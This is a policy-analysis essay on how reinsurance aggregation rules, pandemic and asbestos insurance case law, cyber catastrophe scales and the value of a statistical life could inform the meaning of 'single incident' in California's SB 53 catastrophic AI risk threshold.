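A researcher testing for bunching in the choice of scenarios would need a list of every scenario a company had considered, including those it dropped, with the estimated harm from each. Google has not published its estimates for weapons. Bunching should be easier to detect at California's scope threshold of 10^26 training operations, because a developer chooses how much computing power to use. But a cluster of models just below the threshold would not prove that developers were avoiding the law, since better algorithms could also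 have reduced the computing power they needed.

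## How reinsurance decides which losses form one catastrophe

Under California's SB 53, a harm must come from a single incident to count as catastrophic, but the law does not define "single incident." Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have argued about a very similar question for decades, because their contracts often pay only if many small losses count as one large one.

An insurer can usually pay for ordinary house fires out of its premiums, since about the same number happen each year. A hurricane is harder to afford because it damages thousands of insured homes at once. The insurer therefore buys catastrophe excess-of-loss reinsurance. The insurer bears the losses from each catastrophe up to a fixed amount, called the retention or deductible, and the reinsurer pays the losses above that, up to a limit. *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation* (Menzies,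 2024) explains that almost every such contract has to define a "loss occurrence", the set of individual losses that count as one. The retention applies separately to each loss occurrence.

### One event or twenty

Suppose an insurer with a retention of £10 million pays 20 claims of £5 million each, or £100 million in all. If the claims form one loss occurrence, the reinsurer pays £90 million. If they are 20 separate occurrences, none reaches the retention and the reinsurer pays nothing.

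More generally, suppose losses with a total of L fall into n equal occurrences and the retention is R. As long as no occurrence exceeds the contract's limit, the reinsurer pays:

**L − nR, or nothing if this is negative**

Two occurrences of £50 million would bring the insurer £80 million, and five of £20 million would bring it £50 million.

The limit can reverse the result. If the reinsurer pays at most £40 million per occurrence and the contract restores the limit after the first, the insurer would get £40 million for one occurrence of £100 million but £80 million for two of £50 million. Insurers therefore sometimes want to combine losses and sometimes to separate them, whereas under SB 53 a company that wants fewer duties always does better by separating them.

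The insurer also has to pay losses below the retention itself, so it has a strong reason to keep estimating them. But when a harm is below California's threshold, the loss may fall on the public instead of on the company that assesses the risk.

### Cause, place and time

Most contracts combine losses that share a cause, but which losses they combine depends on the wording. In *AXA Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field*, a 1996 case about losses at the Lloyd's insurance market, the House of Lords held that an "event" is narrower than an "originating cause". An event happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way, whereas an originating cause can be a continuing situation. A contract that uses "originating cause" will therefore usually combine more losses.

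A year earlier, the Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of what counts as an event in *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp*. An underwriter at Lloyd's had written 32 reinsurance contracts covering asbestosis claims without properly assessing the risk. His ignorance led him to write all 32, but the court refused to treat that ignorance as one event, contrasting a particular hurricane with the Hundred Years' War.

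A flaw in an AI model can resemble that underwriter's ignorance, because it is present the whole time and does damage whenever someone encounters it. Under the reasoning in these two cases, the losses might share an originating cause without arising from one event.

Many contracts add a time limit, known as an hours clause. Menzies gives the standard periods as 72, 96 or 168 hours, and up to 504 hours (three weeks) for some dangers. If a hurricane lasts 144 hours and the limit is 72, the insurer must divide its losses into two occurrences. If it loses £9 million in each half of the storm and its retention is £10 million, it recovers nothing. It would have recovered £8 million if the losses had counted as one occurrence. Some contracts allow only one such period for each catastrophe, and losses outside it do not count.

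The parties can also agree on when the period may start. In a sample contract in Law Insider's *Loss occurrence*, the general limit is 168 hours, but the period for a named storm runs from the date of the first official watch or warning, which leaves less room to dispute the start date. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a company could reasonably wonder whether a month of related failures counts as one incident.

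### Industry thresholds and yearly totals

The insurance industry also has a dollar threshold for catastrophes. Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk, assigns a catastrophe number to an event in the United States if it expects the event to cause more than $25 million in insured property losses. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, the event must also affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. Verisk still lists the $25 million threshold, which is a fortieth of California's property-damage threshold for catastrophic AI risk.

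A fire that destroyed one firm's $500 million factory would exceed $25 million but fail the second condition, because it would affect only one policyholder. PCS has a separate service for such losses of $250 million or more, according to Verisk.

The threshold also varies by country. Verisk's guide, from about 2022, gives C$25 million for Canada, $2 billion for Japan and $2.5 billion for the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. When a storm crosses the border between the United States and Canada, PCS checks each country's losses against that country's threshold, so the same storm can be a catastrophe in one and not in the other. The Asian thresholds are higher because PCS uses a simpler method there, with less data from insurers. PCS was looking for ways to lower them.

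Aggregate covers add up losses over a period, usually a year, whether or not they come from the same event. The reinsurer pays once the total passes a yearly retention. The table applies several rules to the 20 claims of £5 million. The hours clause calculation assumes that one four-week catastrophe causes five of the claims each week.

| Counting rule | How the claims count | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---:|
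| One event, £10 million retention | One loss of £100 million | £90 million |
| Separate events, £10 million retention | Twenty losses of £5 million | Nothing |
| 168-hour limit, several periods allowed | Four losses of £25 million | £60 million |
| 168-hour limit, one period allowed | One loss of £25 million | £15 million |
| Aggregate cover, £60 million yearly retention | A yearly total of £100 million | £40 million |

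Insurers can use more than one of these rules. They can buy catastrophe cover for a hurricane and aggregate cover for a year with many smaller storms, and a single contract can contain both kinds of rule. In a judgment published by BAILII, a database of British and Irish law, a reinsurer had bought cover for itself with a limit of $5 million per occurrence. For floods and earthquakes, the limit applied instead to the year's total losses from each.

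SB 53 uses only the per-event rule, but lawmakers could add a yearly total alongside it.

### Was the pandemic one catastrophe?

The COVID-19 pandemic tested these rules on a nationwide harm that lasted for months. When the British government closed nurseries from 20 March 2020, two insurers, Covéa and Markel, had to compensate many of them for lost business. Both had property catastrophe reinsurance with a retention of £10 million, and both contracts combined losses that arose directly from "one catastrophe". Covéa claimed about £69 million from its reinsurer, UnipolSai, according to Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*. Markel claimed from General Reinsurance.

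UnipolSai first argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent and had to damage property, whereas the spread of a disease was only a continuing state of affairs. The history of the contract wording gave this argument some support. The standard clause dates from the 1960s, according to CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds*. Its drafters replaced "event" with "catastrophe" after reinsurers realised that they might have to pay for losses that built up over a long winter freeze. One of the drafters later wrote that the new word implied something violent.

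Mr Justice Foxton, who heard both cases in the Commercial Court, rejected the argument in early 2024. The contracts did not mention violence or suddenness, although the drafters may have had violent events in mind. The contracts also listed dangers such as floods and riots, which can develop gradually. Since the 1960s, property insurers had begun to cover lost business even without physical damage, and reinsurers knew this.

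The judge declined to define a catastrophe for all purposes, but HFW's *Reinsurance "catastrophes" and "hours clauses"* sets out what he looked for in these contracts:

- It must be able to cause the individual losses directly.
- It must be a coherent and identifiable happening, and large losses alone do not make it one.
- It should be possible to tell roughly when it begins and ends.
- It should bring a large change for the worse.

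Under the second condition, an insurer cannot combine thousands of unrelated claims into one catastrophe, even if their total bankrupts it. The 100 deaths a year in Small risk would probably fail this condition too, since nothing identifiable happens apart from the deaths themselves.

The arbitrators in the Covéa case had identified the catastrophe as the outbreak in the weeks before the closures, while those in the Markel case had identified it as the government's order to close. The judge let both conclusions stand. He also noted that the outbreak would have met a requirement that a catastrophe be sudden, because infections rose exponentially in the first three weeks of March.

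Menzies doubts that the judge's test will exclude states of affairs as well as the judge expected. If a catastrophe needs only a definable beginning and end and a bad enough period between them, some very long states of affairs might qualify. This criticism is reasonable, although the requirement that the catastrophe directly cause each loss would still exclude many of them.

### When a closed nursery suffers its loss

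The second dispute was about the hours clause, which allowed 168 hours, but the nurseries stayed closed until July. The reinsurers argued that a nursery suffered a new loss every day it was closed, so only the first week counted. If Covéa's £69 million had built up evenly over 15 weeks, one week's share would have been about £4.6 million, less than half the retention, and the reinsurer would have owed nothing. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) reports that the appeal judges noticed this problem and doubted that a week of lost business would often exceed £10 million.

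The arbitrators had also disagreed on this point. Markel's arbitrators had accepted the daily approach, while Covéa's had treated the whole loss as happening when each nursery closed. Foxton sided with Covéa's arbitrators for both contracts. When a storm wrecks a shop and the owner loses six months of trade, insurers already date the lost trade to the day of the storm, and he saw no good reason to treat a forced closure differently. Dividing the losses by day would also have been awkward, since a closed business's costs and savings do not arrive evenly.

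The Court of Appeal upheld his decision on both points in September 2024. According to Estates Gazette's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance plc*, the court called the reinsurers' approach to the hours clause artificial and agreed that each nursery's loss happened only once, however long the nursery went on losing money. Markel's case had settled before the hearing. The appeal ruling was still good authority in April 2026, when the Commercial Court cited it in another pandemic case.

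The ruling helps with long-lasting harm only when each victim's harm has a clear starting date, as when a nursery closes on one day and loses money for months. In an outbreak, each death is a new loss with its own date, so the deaths would not all count as losses on the day of the first infection.

### The same pandemic as many events

In that later case, the word was "event". W.R. Berkley, an insurance group, had paid claims for 174 conferences, sports fixtures and other gatherings that organisers cancelled in England and six American states during the pandemic. Its reinsurance had a deductible of $1 million for losses "arising out of one event".

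Berkley combined the cancellations in each jurisdiction, which gave it seven large losses. The reinsurers wanted to count each of the 174 cancelled gatherings as its own event, and only 40 of them cost more than $1 million. The Commercial Court's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026) gives the total claim as about $177 million on Berkley's method and about $40 million on the reinsurers', before either amount is split among the companies that shared the risk.

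Mr Justice Waksman held that an event here meant what caused the losses, not the gathering that someone cancelled. He looked for a single government measure, usually a jurisdiction's first restriction on large gatherings. Later rules that merely continued it did not start new events. He did not accept Berkley's broadest argument, that a group of government measures taken over a short time was one event. A few cancellations came too early for the first restriction to have caused them, so their losses could not be combined with the rest. 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited* reports that Berkley recovered about $49.5 million plus interest, out of a net claim of about $61 million against the reinsurers that had not settled. CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (2026), a September review, describes the ruling and reports no appeal.

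The judges in the two cases counted the same pandemic differently. In Covéa's case, the outbreak across the whole of the United Kingdom was one catastrophe. In Berkley's, the English measures of 16, 21, 23 and 26 March 2020 were four separate occurrences, according to Solicitors Journal's *WRBC Corporate Member Ltd v AXA XL Syndicate Ltd*. These results are consistent because the judges were interpreting different contracts, but they suggest that much might depend on how a court interprets "incident" in SB 53. English reinsurance cases would not bind a California court, but it could find at least two reasonable answers in them.

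### Cyberattacks with thousands of victims

Place and time are less useful for grouping digital losses because a fault can appear in many countries at once, so the industry has developed separate event definitions. PCS counts a cyber catastrophe when the industry's insured losses reach $250 million, ten times its threshold for an American storm. The total includes "silent" cyber losses, which insurers pay under policies that neither mention nor exclude cyberattacks. PCS also tracks incidents that cost a single policyholder's insurers at least $20 million.

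The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, rates major cyber events on a public scale from Category 1 to Category 5, much like the one used for hurricanes. The scale starts at £100 million of economic damage, and Category 5 begins above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. One of the centre's main aims is to give insurers a consistent definition of a systemic cyber event, meaning one that affects many organisations at once.

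The centre uses two measures, the total cost and the number of organisations affected. An organisation counts if the event costs its British operations at least £1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. This low bar matters for correlated harm because a small firm's loss counts toward the event even if it isn't catastrophic for that firm. The centre applies its £100 million threshold to the combined losses.

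RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre* reports that the centre completed two assessments in 2025. The first treated the April attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one Category 2 event with a cost of £270 million to £440 million. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that one attacker had claimed responsibility, which is a reason to combine the two companies' losses.

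In the other event, hackers attacked a single company, Jaguar Land Rover. It had to shut factories for weeks, and its suppliers lost orders. The centre estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion, across more than 5,000 organisations (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). It rated the event Category 3. Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, but it warned that the cost could rise if production took longer to recover, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

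The scale leaves out legal liability, fines and the effects on individuals, partly because those costs are not known soon after an attack. In a trial in 2024, the centre found that the most discussed attacks did not necessarily cost the British economy the most. Computer Weekly gives the example of the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file transfer service, which exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. A scale that counts only organisations' costs could rate such an attack low even if the leak did great harm to individuals.

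According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, insurers had been waiting to see how the centre handled real events before writing its categories into their policies. The centre has issued only two ratings, which is little to base a contract on. It is also unclear how well its scale, built mainly around attacks, would suit AI failures that involve no attacker.

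### Insurers and a shared AI failure

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which also writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

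Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI had gone wrong, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once.

Under a strict single-incident rule, a loss may no longer count as a catastrophe if it is divided among thousands of firms. Kalinich's reasoning is nearly the reverse, because an insurer of those firms fears the loss precisely because it has so many victims. Insurers' concern is evidence that Shared fault is a serious kind of risk, but not that it is likely. They may exclude a risk because they expect it to happen, or only because they have too little data to price it.

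An exclusion also shifts the cost of the failure without preventing it. The cost goes back to the firms that use the model, and they may not know that their policies have changed.

A related problem is that AI data centres increasingly hold more value in one place than ordinary insurers and reinsurers can cover, according to CPB Law. Insurers and brokers are therefore exploring catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion, in which investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The aim is to spread a correlated loss among more people instead of excluding it from coverage.

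### Release and Shared fault under these rules

Release, the outbreak that kills 500 people, counts as one catastrophe under most of the reinsurance rules. Whether Shared fault, the flaw that costs 10,000 firms $200,000 each, also counts as one depends heavily on the wording. The table treats the deaths in Release as if they were insured losses.

| Rule | Release | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Yes, if the release is the event | Only if something specific, such as a faulty update, set off the losses |
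| One catastrophe, as in Covéa's contract | Yes | Perhaps, if the failures began and ended together |
| One originating cause | Yes | Probably |
| 168-hour limit | Only the deaths within the same week | Only the failures within the same week |
| Yearly total | Yes | Yes |

The choice of event matters even for Release. Britain's Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak as a whole lacked the unity of time, place and manner that an event requires. The deliberate release of a pathogen has all three, so a lawyer would probably rely on the release as the event rather than the spread that followed.

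A 168-hour limit could exclude Release altogether. If the 500 deaths were spread evenly over ten weeks, no 168-hour period would have more than 50 deaths, so the outbreak would not pass California's threshold for deaths and serious injuries unless enough survivors were also seriously injured. Legislators who borrowed an hours clause to clarify "single incident" would need a much longer period for disease than for an explosion.

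For Shared fault, suppose one insurer covers all 10,000 firms and has a retention of $10 million per event. The same flaw can cause the same $2 billion of losses but leave different amounts above the retention. If a faulty update hits every firm on the same morning, the losses would very likely form one event, with $1.99 billion above the retention. If each firm's failure is a separate event, none of the losses exceed the retention. If the flaw affects 200 firms a week for 50 weeks, and the contract allows several 168-hour periods, each week's losses are $40 million. That leaves $30 million a week above the retention, or $1.5 billion in total.

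PCS would count the losses in Shared fault as a cyber catastrophe if it treated the flaw as one cyber event and insurance covered at least $250 million of the $2 billion. SB 53's conduct list would still exclude Shared fault, no matter how a court defined an incident.

### A contract is not a safety test

Reinsurance offers tested ways to define an incident, but courts apply them after the losses have happened. Waksman had to decide what caused each of 174 cancellations, and he could compare their dates with those of the government measures. A company assessing a model before release has no such dates. To judge whether a flaw would cause one large loss or thousands of separate ones, it would have to predict how many clients will use the model, whether they will use it for the same tasks, and how quickly someone will notice the flaw.

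Even after a catastrophe, its size can take a long time to determine. PCS took four months to reach a final estimate for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina.

Reinsurers do have to think ahead when they set a price, and the pandemic cases show that they can get it badly wrong. But a mistake in a contract mostly moves money between two companies that negotiated the wording, and each has an interest in challenging the other's reading. An AI company that writes its own definition of an incident has no counterparty to challenge it. If it wrongly treats a shared flaw as thousands of minor faults and decides not to test for it, a court may later make it pay the firms that lost money, but by then it is too late for testing to prevent the loss.

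## How insurers count harm that builds up over years

Judges in the pandemic cases could tell when a government had closed a nursery or banned a large gathering, but a disease that develops over decades has no such date. This causes trouble for liability insurance, which pays for harm that a business does to other people, because a policy traditionally covers only injuries that happen while it is in force. If a worker breathes in a dangerous dust for twenty years, the dust's manufacturer may have had several insurers in that time, and each can argue that the injury happened while another insurer's policy was in force.

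American insurers' standard liability policy covered "accidents" until 1966, when they switched to "occurrence", which they defined to include continuous or repeated exposure to harmful conditions. The California Supreme Court's *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995) recounts this change. The cause of an injury no longer had to be sudden, but the injury still had to happen during the policy period, and the new wording did not define when a slowly developing disease counts as happening.

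### The cost of asbestos

Asbestos became the main test of that wording. Builders used it widely because it resists heat, but its fibres lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer or asbestosis, scarring that gradually makes it hard to breathe. The typical asbestosis patient has breathed in fibres at work for at least ten years, and symptoms can take twenty years or more to appear.

Medical researchers had known the cause of asbestosis since at least the 1930s, according to the federal appeals ruling *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (6th Cir. 1980). Forty-Eight, a manufacturer, kept using asbestos in its products until 1970. It faced 251 lawsuits when a lower court ruled on its insurance in 1978, and more than 1,370 by the summer of 1979.

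The rating agency AM Best expects asbestos to eventually cost the American insurance industry $100 billion. Insurers recorded $1.5 billion of new asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years, according to AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*. Old policies can stay costly for a long time. *Calif. Long-Tail Ruling Continues Policyholder-Friendly Trend* (Mandelbaum and Goodwin, 2024) describes a policy that Truck Insurance Exchange sold in 1974 with no limit on the number of claims it would cover. The insurer became responsible for tens of thousands of asbestos claims against one cement company.

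### Four ways to date a disease

Courts have used four rules, known as triggers, to decide which years' policies cover a slow injury:

- **Exposure:** the injury happens while the person is breathing in the fibres.
- **Injury in fact:** it begins when the evidence, looking back, shows that the person first suffered real harm.
- **Manifestation:** it happens when symptoms appear or a doctor can diagnose the disease.
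- **Continuous trigger:** it happens throughout, from the first exposure until the disease appears, and longer if the damage continues.

The Sixth Circuit chose the exposure rule, partly because doctors had testified that tissue damage starts soon after the first fibres enter the lungs. The judges also saw that a manufacturer would probably be unable to buy insurance by the time most workers fell ill, so a manifestation rule would make its earlier policies nearly worthless.

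Two years later, in *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), the First Circuit adopted the manifestation rule. One expert had testified that more than 90% of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos, and the court thought a person with such tiny scars would not say she had an injury or disease.

In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit treated the whole process, from the first exposure to the appearance of the disease, as one injury. Every insurer that provided coverage during that period was liable in full, up to its policy's limit. This approach became known as the continuous trigger, and California's Supreme Court later adopted a continuous trigger in a case about pollution from a pesticide maker's waste.

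Injury in fact follows the medical facts most closely, but it is expensive to apply. The Second Circuit adopted it in *American Home Products Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1984), which involved 54 lawsuits over six drugs, and accepted that courts would have to examine the evidence case by case. The Sixth Circuit had considered something similar for asbestos, but nobody in the case wanted to pay for medical hearings in thousands of lawsuits.

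In *Manifestation*, a law review note criticising the First Circuit's decision, Layton finds that the three asbestos cases had essentially the same facts and issues. The companies' arguments fitted their insurance histories. Forty-Eight had bought insurance since 1955 and argued for the exposure trigger. Eagle-Picher had no asbestos coverage before 1968 and argued for the manifestation trigger, then asked for the continuous trigger after *Keene* made it available. The lower court in Forty-Eight's case noted that many insurers arguing for manifestation had at first accepted exposure.

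### One worker's claim

Forty-Eight's policies show how much the choice of date matters. The company had no insurance before October 1955. The Insurance Company of North America (INA) then covered it until October 1972. Four other insurers followed, the last of which was Liberty Mutual, whose coverage began in November 1976.

Suppose a worker breathed in Forty-Eight's asbestos from October 1950 to October 1970, learned in 1977 that he had asbestosis, and won $200,000. Under the Sixth Circuit's exposure rule, each insurer pays for the share of exposure years it covered, and the manufacturer pays for its uninsured years. INA covered 15 of the 20 years, so it owes $150,000 and Forty-Eight owes $50,000. Under the manifestation rule, Liberty Mutual owes the full $200,000 because it was the insurer in 1977, and INA owes nothing. Liberty Mutual owes this even though the worker's exposure ended six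 years before it began insuring Forty-Eight.

Under *Keene*, Forty-Eight could choose any one of the five insurers to pay, up to the limit of a single policy, and leave the insurers to divide the cost among themselves. The company would owe nothing for its five uninsured years.

All these rules determine when one person's injury happened. They don't combine one worker's disease with another's, so they cannot by themselves count many small harms as one large one.

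### Counting by defect

Batch clauses can group harm that builds up over years, because they treat injuries from the same defective product, or from one production run, as a single occurrence. Venable's *Making the Most of Your Product Liability Insurance* (2026) gives the example of a company that settles 50 claims for $400,000 each, with a deductible of $500,000 per occurrence. Without a batch clause, no claim exceeds the deductible, so the company pays the whole $20 million. With one, the company pays $500,000 and the insurer pays the other $19.5 million, if the policy's limit is high enough.

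Some batch clauses also set a date for the combined loss. The toy company Mattel had policies that combined injuries from "substantially similar" products with a shared defect and treated them all as happening when the person who filed the first claim was injured, according to the National Law Review's *Toy Story Insurance Lessons Mattel Defect Case*. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Rules That Bodily Injury Claims Arising From Policyholder's Products Constitute a Single Occurrence* (2025) reports that a Delaware court counted injuries to infants from one product line as a single occurrence.

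The date of loss can be artificial. In *National Union Fire Insurance v. Federal Insurance Company*, a case about faulty air intakes on trucks, an insurer's analyst wrote that the company had "created a date of loss" from the first court summons. According to Simpson Thacher's *Eighth Circuit Rules That Batch Clause Operates To Combine All Damage* (2019), the Eighth Circuit agreed that the batch clause combined damage from several policy years but upheld a finding that the company had made two separate batches.

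A common cause can be as hard to define as a common event. The policy in *Allianz Insurance Company v. Guidant Corporation* combined claims only if the products had the same known or suspected defect, identified in the same advisory memorandum. The manufacturer of an implantable graft wanted to combine all claims about the device, whatever the defect, but the courts refused, according to Mondaq's *Strict Interpretation of Batch Clause Upheld in Product Liability Case*. Under such a clause, harms also remain separate until someone identifies the defect in a memorandum.

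### Counting by the date of the claim

In 1986, the American insurance industry introduced another solution for general business liability, the claims-made policy. The older kind of policy covers injuries that happen during its term, no matter how late the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during its term, as long as the injury happened after an agreed date. Each claim then falls under only one year's policy, which makes an insurer's costs easier to predict.

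It also leaves more of the risk with the business and its victims. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives an example in which three people are injured in 1986 and the insurer does not renew the policy. The business reports two of the injuries within 60 days of the policy's end, and one of those two people claims within five years. The insurer pays only that claim, whereas an older policy would have covered all three. The business could have bought unlimited time for late claims, for up to twice its last premium.

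A five-year extension is little use for harms like those of DES, a drug that women took to prevent miscarriages, because its effects became evident only when their children reached adulthood. An insurer can also exclude a specific hazard at renewal. In another of GAO's examples, a firm's employees are exposed to a cancer-causing substance, and the insurer excludes future exposure to it from the next year's policy. The insurer must still offer to cover claims from the earlier exposure, but the firm loses insurance for any further exposure just as evidence of danger appears.

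### Forecasting claims before they arrive

Insurers have to set money aside for injuries that nobody has yet claimed for. A simple forecast multiplies the number of people exposed, the share who will fall ill, the share of those who will claim, and the average payment. If a million people are exposed, 1% fall ill, half of those claim and each receives $200,000, the cost is $1 billion. The cost rises to $4 billion if 2% fall ill and all of them claim.

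The number of claims and the size of payments depend on lawyers and courts as well as medicine, so even good health data may not produce a good forecast. AM Best raised its estimate of asbestos losses by $10 billion in 2012, to $85 billion (Insurance Journal, 2012). It added another $15 billion in 2016, saying that better treatment, earlier diagnosis and changing legal strategies made the final cost hard to determine (Insurance Journal, 2016).

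Insurers were also slow to set aside money for the losses. A leading court ruling in 1973 allowed large numbers of asbestos lawsuits to follow. By 1994, insurers had paid or set aside only 33% of what AM Best then thought asbestos and environmental claims would cost, according to the consultancy KCIC.

PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, may be a newer example of this problem. KCIC noted that AM Best had discussed PFAS lawsuits at length in an earlier report, and wondered whether the agency would raise its estimate of environmental losses. AM Best kept it at $46 billion in 2025. The estimate could still rise, since the asbestos revisions came decades after the first lawsuits.

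An accurate forecast does not necessarily prevent harm. The D.C. Circuit found that by about 1976 it was widely known that prolonged exposure to asbestos was likely to cause disease, even though thousands of future patients had no symptoms yet. Insurers responded by refusing to sell adequate cover for it. The court did not let them use this knowledge to escape policies they had already sold, but its ruling could not undo the exposure of people who had already breathed in the fibres.

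### Slow harm under each rule

The table shows how each insurance rule would count Slow harm, which causes 20 deaths a year for ten years, and whether any single loss would pass California's threshold.

| Rule | How it counts the deaths | More than 50 in one loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Separately, in the years when each person relied on the advice | No |
| Injury in fact | Separately, from each person's first proven harm | No |
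| Manifestation | Separately, when each person's harm became apparent | No |
| Continuous trigger | Separately, in every year from first reliance to death | No |
| Batch clause | Together, if the same defect caused them | Yes, in the third year |
| Claims-made policy | Separately, by the date of each claim | No, unless it has a batch clause |

Only the batch clause makes Slow harm large enough, and California's conduct list would still exclude it.

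Aggregate covers add up each year's losses, and the total depends heavily on which date is used. Counted by date of death, the total is 20 every year and never reaches 50. But if the families learn of the link only in the tenth year and all claim at once, the total by date of claim is zero for nine years and then 200. It stays at zero if nobody ever finds the link.

### What could carry over to AI

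Legislators could borrow the batch clause's main idea and combine harms that share a cause, even if they happen years apart. They would have to say what counts as the same defect. If a company updates its model every month, wording like Mattel's might treat the versions as substantially similar products and combine their harms. A rule like Guidant's might count harms from dangerous advice about medication separately from harms from dangerous advice about suicide, even if both came from the same model.

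A common-cause rule would also require records from the start. The D.C. Circuit noted that asbestos victims could win their lawsuits without proving the full extent of their exposure, but insurers needed that information to divide the cost. Where several manufacturers' products might have been involved, the court presumed that the victim had been exposed to each product throughout, unless an insurer could show otherwise. AI companies are better placed because they can log which version of a model gave which advice. But those logs would help only if companies kept them for years and investigators could connect them to later deaths, which would raise privacy concerns.

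The asbestos rules are a discouraging model in one respect, because courts worked out most of them after the harm had occurred, at great expense. Keene alone faced more than 6,000 lawsuits, and the Sixth Circuit admitted that it had "no truly satisfactory solution".

Writing a rule in advance should prevent some of these disputes, but the 1966 policy did not prevent them all. One of its drafters expected that several policies might cover the same cumulative injury, yet courts still disagreed about when such an injury happened. A law that replaced "single incident" with "common cause" without defining the defect or the date would invite the same disputes.

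## How the value of a statistical life counts small risks to many people

When a small risk is spread over many people, nobody may ever learn who died of it, but regulators still have to decide whether reducing it is worth the cost. To decide, American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount of money people trade for small reductions in their risk of death, added up until the reductions equal one expected death.

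Suppose 100,000 people each face an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $130 to remove the risk, together they would pay $13 million, and that is the VSL. In general:

**VSL = amount a person would pay ÷ reduction in that person's risk of death**

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) denies that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price the government has put on individual lives, although the name suggests it is. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed renaming it the "value of mortality risk" and using a smaller unit, the "micro-risk", which is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. At a VSL of $13 million, removing a micro-risk is worth $13.

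### Wages, surveys and the official figures

Economists often estimate the VSL from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,300 more a year and raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Workers who take the riskier job accept $13 million in extra pay per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists have to separate the extra pay for danger from the extra pay for skill or night shifts. The estimate also means little if workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are.

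In surveys, researchers ask people directly how much they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Surveys can include retired people and cover risks that no job involves, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Purchases of smoke detectors and safer cars provide a third kind of evidence.

Federal agencies use similar values. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) figure as $14.1 million for deaths in 2026. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026) reports that this came to $12 million in recent rules.

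Despite this agreement, the estimates are quite uncertain. HHS also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. *Revisiting EPA’s VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) reports that EPA's figure rests on 17 wage studies and five survey studies from 1974 to 1991, and concludes that newer research is good enough to support a revision. EPA (2024) advises its analysts that the VSL should ideally reflect the preferences of the people a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces. In practice, analysts have to borrow estimates from existing studies of other people and other risks.

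### Injury, illness and delay

Agencies value injuries differently from deaths. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* sets separate values for preventing injuries. HHS can use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. HHS calculates the value of one quality-adjusted life year by dividing its VSL by the number that a 40-year-old can expect, after discounting the later ones. At a discount rate of 3%, the value is $726,000. An injury that took away two years of full health would therefore count as about $1.45 million, or a tenth of the VSL.

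EPA has usually valued an illness at the cost of treating it, plus lost days of work and school. As Milford notes, this leaves out pain and suffering, so it understates what people would pay to stay well.

Delay also lowers the value. If exposure to a dust today causes a death in 20 years, as with asbestos, a VSL of $13 million falls to $7.2 million at a 3% discount rate and $3.4 million at 7%. EPA (2024) added calculations at 2%, which would give $8.7 million. Milford argues that discounting makes some sense even for health, since people may reasonably prefer a later risk to an earlier one, partly because treatments could improve. HHS offsets some of the discount by assuming that the VSL will grow by about 1.1% a year as people earn more, which raises the 3% figure to $9 million.

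The discount rate matters less for Slow harm because its 200 deaths are spread over only ten years. They are valued at $2.6 billion without discounting, and at about $2.3 billion with a 3% rate if the first 20 happen this year. But if each death came decades after the advice, the rate could matter more than any other assumption.

### From polluted air to a dollar figure

Air pollution is the best-developed example of how to count a diffuse harm. Fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other common causes of death. A doctor usually can't tell which of these deaths would have happened in cleaner air. For decades, EPA estimated the total anyway, in three steps:

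1. It used an air-quality model to compare people's exposure with and without a proposed rule.
2. It used studies of large populations to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the lower exposure would prevent.
3. It multiplied the deaths by the VSL and added the value of the illnesses.

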